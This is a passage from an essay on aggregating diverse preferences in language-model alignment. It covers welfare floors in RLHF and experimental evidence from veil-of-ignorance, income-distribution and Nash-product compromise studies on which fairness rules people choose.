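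Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop this idea for language models. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they measure welfare relative to a coin toss. Let $d_g(z)$ be group $g$'s reward for the first response minus its reward for the second in comparison $z$, and let $p(z)$ be the chance that the model gives the first. The group's welfare is

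$$V_g=\mathbb{E}_z\big[d_g(z)\,\big(p(z)-\tfrac12\big)\big].$$

A welfare of zero means the group does as well as if the model had chosen between the responses at random. Only differences in reward appear in the formula, so the missing constant doesn't matter. A floor at zero doesn't need a common unit either, because a change of unit can't turn a gain into a loss. The average that the developer maximises still needs a common unit.

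Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four possible floors:

- Nobody does worse than under a coin toss.
- Nobody does worse than if the model followed a randomly drawn person's wishes, a method that gives people no reason to lie.
- Nobody's welfare falls below zero by more than a set fraction of the most they could gain.
- Nobody gets less than the maxmin value, which makes the result a maxmin choice with ties broken by the average.

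They prove that a floor works like extra weight. If a group would otherwise fall below its floor, the best policy that meets the floor also maximises a weighted average in which that group counts for more. In the running example with mixtures, guaranteeing both groups 12 points leads to two thirds Q and one third R. That mixture also maximises the weighted average when each of B's points counts five times, because Q and R then tie for the highest score.

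A test of the method used data from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Under the plain average, standard RLHF and the random-person method, some people did worse than under a coin toss. The floors prevented this by design, but they lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of that loss. The results depend on preferences estimated from about 57 comparisons per person, and these estimates predicted only about 75% of the choices left out of the fitting. The preferences of some people who seemed to need protection may therefore have been estimated badly.

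A floor for every individual also gives great power to anyone with unusual preferences. If one person's rewards are exactly opposed to the population's average rewards, keeping that person at zero or above forces average welfare to zero or below, even in a population of 2,387. Excluding hostile preferences first and applying floors to groups of a reasonable size would make this much less likely.

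Harsanyi's objection also applies to floors, but only near the threshold. With a floor of 10, the developer must choose Q over a policy that gives A 100 points and B 9.9. Above the floor, B has no special priority. The developer must still decide where to put the floor, just as they must choose the number that controls any of the intermediate rules.

### What people choose

Some experiments support floors. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's predictions that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle of justice and that they would choose the difference principle. Groups discussed how to distribute income before they knew their own position. The main options were the highest minimum, the highest average, and the highest average with either a floor or a limit on inequality. Groups generally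 agreed, as Rawls predicted, but most chose the highest average with a floor. *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) also found that people in an experimental democracy generally accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked a similar question about AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three bots, which most participants believed were human. The four players had fields of differing quality. An AI assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had good fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field was theirs, and others afterwards.

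After the round, participants learned of a new position and chose again. The last column covers only people who would now gain by switching principles. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high for people who had first chosen behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio, choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio, keeping the same principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
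| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Same design, more people | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Played in real time | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the second study, 66% of the veil group kept the principle of helping the worst-off when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% in the veil group and 33% in the other group kept that choice when switching would have benefited them.

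Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to concern for fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons. The fourth study also suggests that self-protection matters, because the veil still had an effect when there was no one else to help. According to *Biases in choices about fairness*, people who dislike risk also tend to dislike inequality, so the two motives are hard to separate.

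These results conflict less with the income experiments than they seem to, because participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Someone who wanted a high total with a decent minimum could not choose that, and might have picked helping the worst-off as the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing principles that include a minimum. Trees are also easier to compare across people than satisfaction with answers, since a tree adds the same amount to anyone's bonus.

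Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested two other rules, one that adds the groups' utilities and one, the Nash product, that multiplies them. American participants read about three equally large groups and chose which of three health proposals was the best compromise. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by 1, 101 and 101 dollars for the three groups, and another would cut it by 51 dollars for each. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product.

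There were 102 participants in each of four conditions, which differed in the charts people saw. When the rules disagreed, people chose the option with the higher product in 67% to 76% of responses with charts and 54% with only numbers. They chose the higher sum in 11% to 18%. The product also did better than maximising the minimum and than a sum with a penalty for inequality. The results with charts are more convincing, because when the sum and the product recommended the same proposal, people without charts chose it only 42% of the time.

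None of these experiments offered regret as an option. Support for the Nash product is indirect evidence that people think in proportions, because the product, like relative regret, ignores the scale of each group's utilities. In the medical-visit scenario, relative regret also picks the equal proposal, with a largest regret of 0.50 against 0.98. But maxmin picks it too, and absolute regret gives a tie because each proposal costs some group 50 dollars, so we can't tell from this scenario which idea people had in mind. The sum and the product also disagreed in only 0.7% to 15% of cases in the three existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined.

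To test regret properly, an experimenter could put people behind a veil of ignorance, show them the running example and ask them to choose among P, Q, R and S. Other participants would see the same table with T added, along with different explanations of why B likes T so much. If people shifted toward options B prefers when B liked T for its better service in B's language, but not when B liked it for its hostility to A, they would be counting unchosen options only when those options create a legitimate complaint. None of the rules here makes that distinction unless someone screens the options first.

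The rules people choose in experiments bear on whether a rule is legitimate, although Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can't settle a moral question. If people choose a rule when they can't favour themselves, and keep it once they know their position, a developer can give users a better reason for the rule than its own preference. But a majority can endorse a rule that treats a small group badly, and a few thousand paid participants can't consent on behalf of everyone who will use a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever sets the weights and floors holds considerable power, and that whoever chooses the raters in ordinary RLHF already exercises it. Members of group B could reasonably ask whether anyone like them helped choose the rule, and whether they can challenge it after seeing the model's answers.
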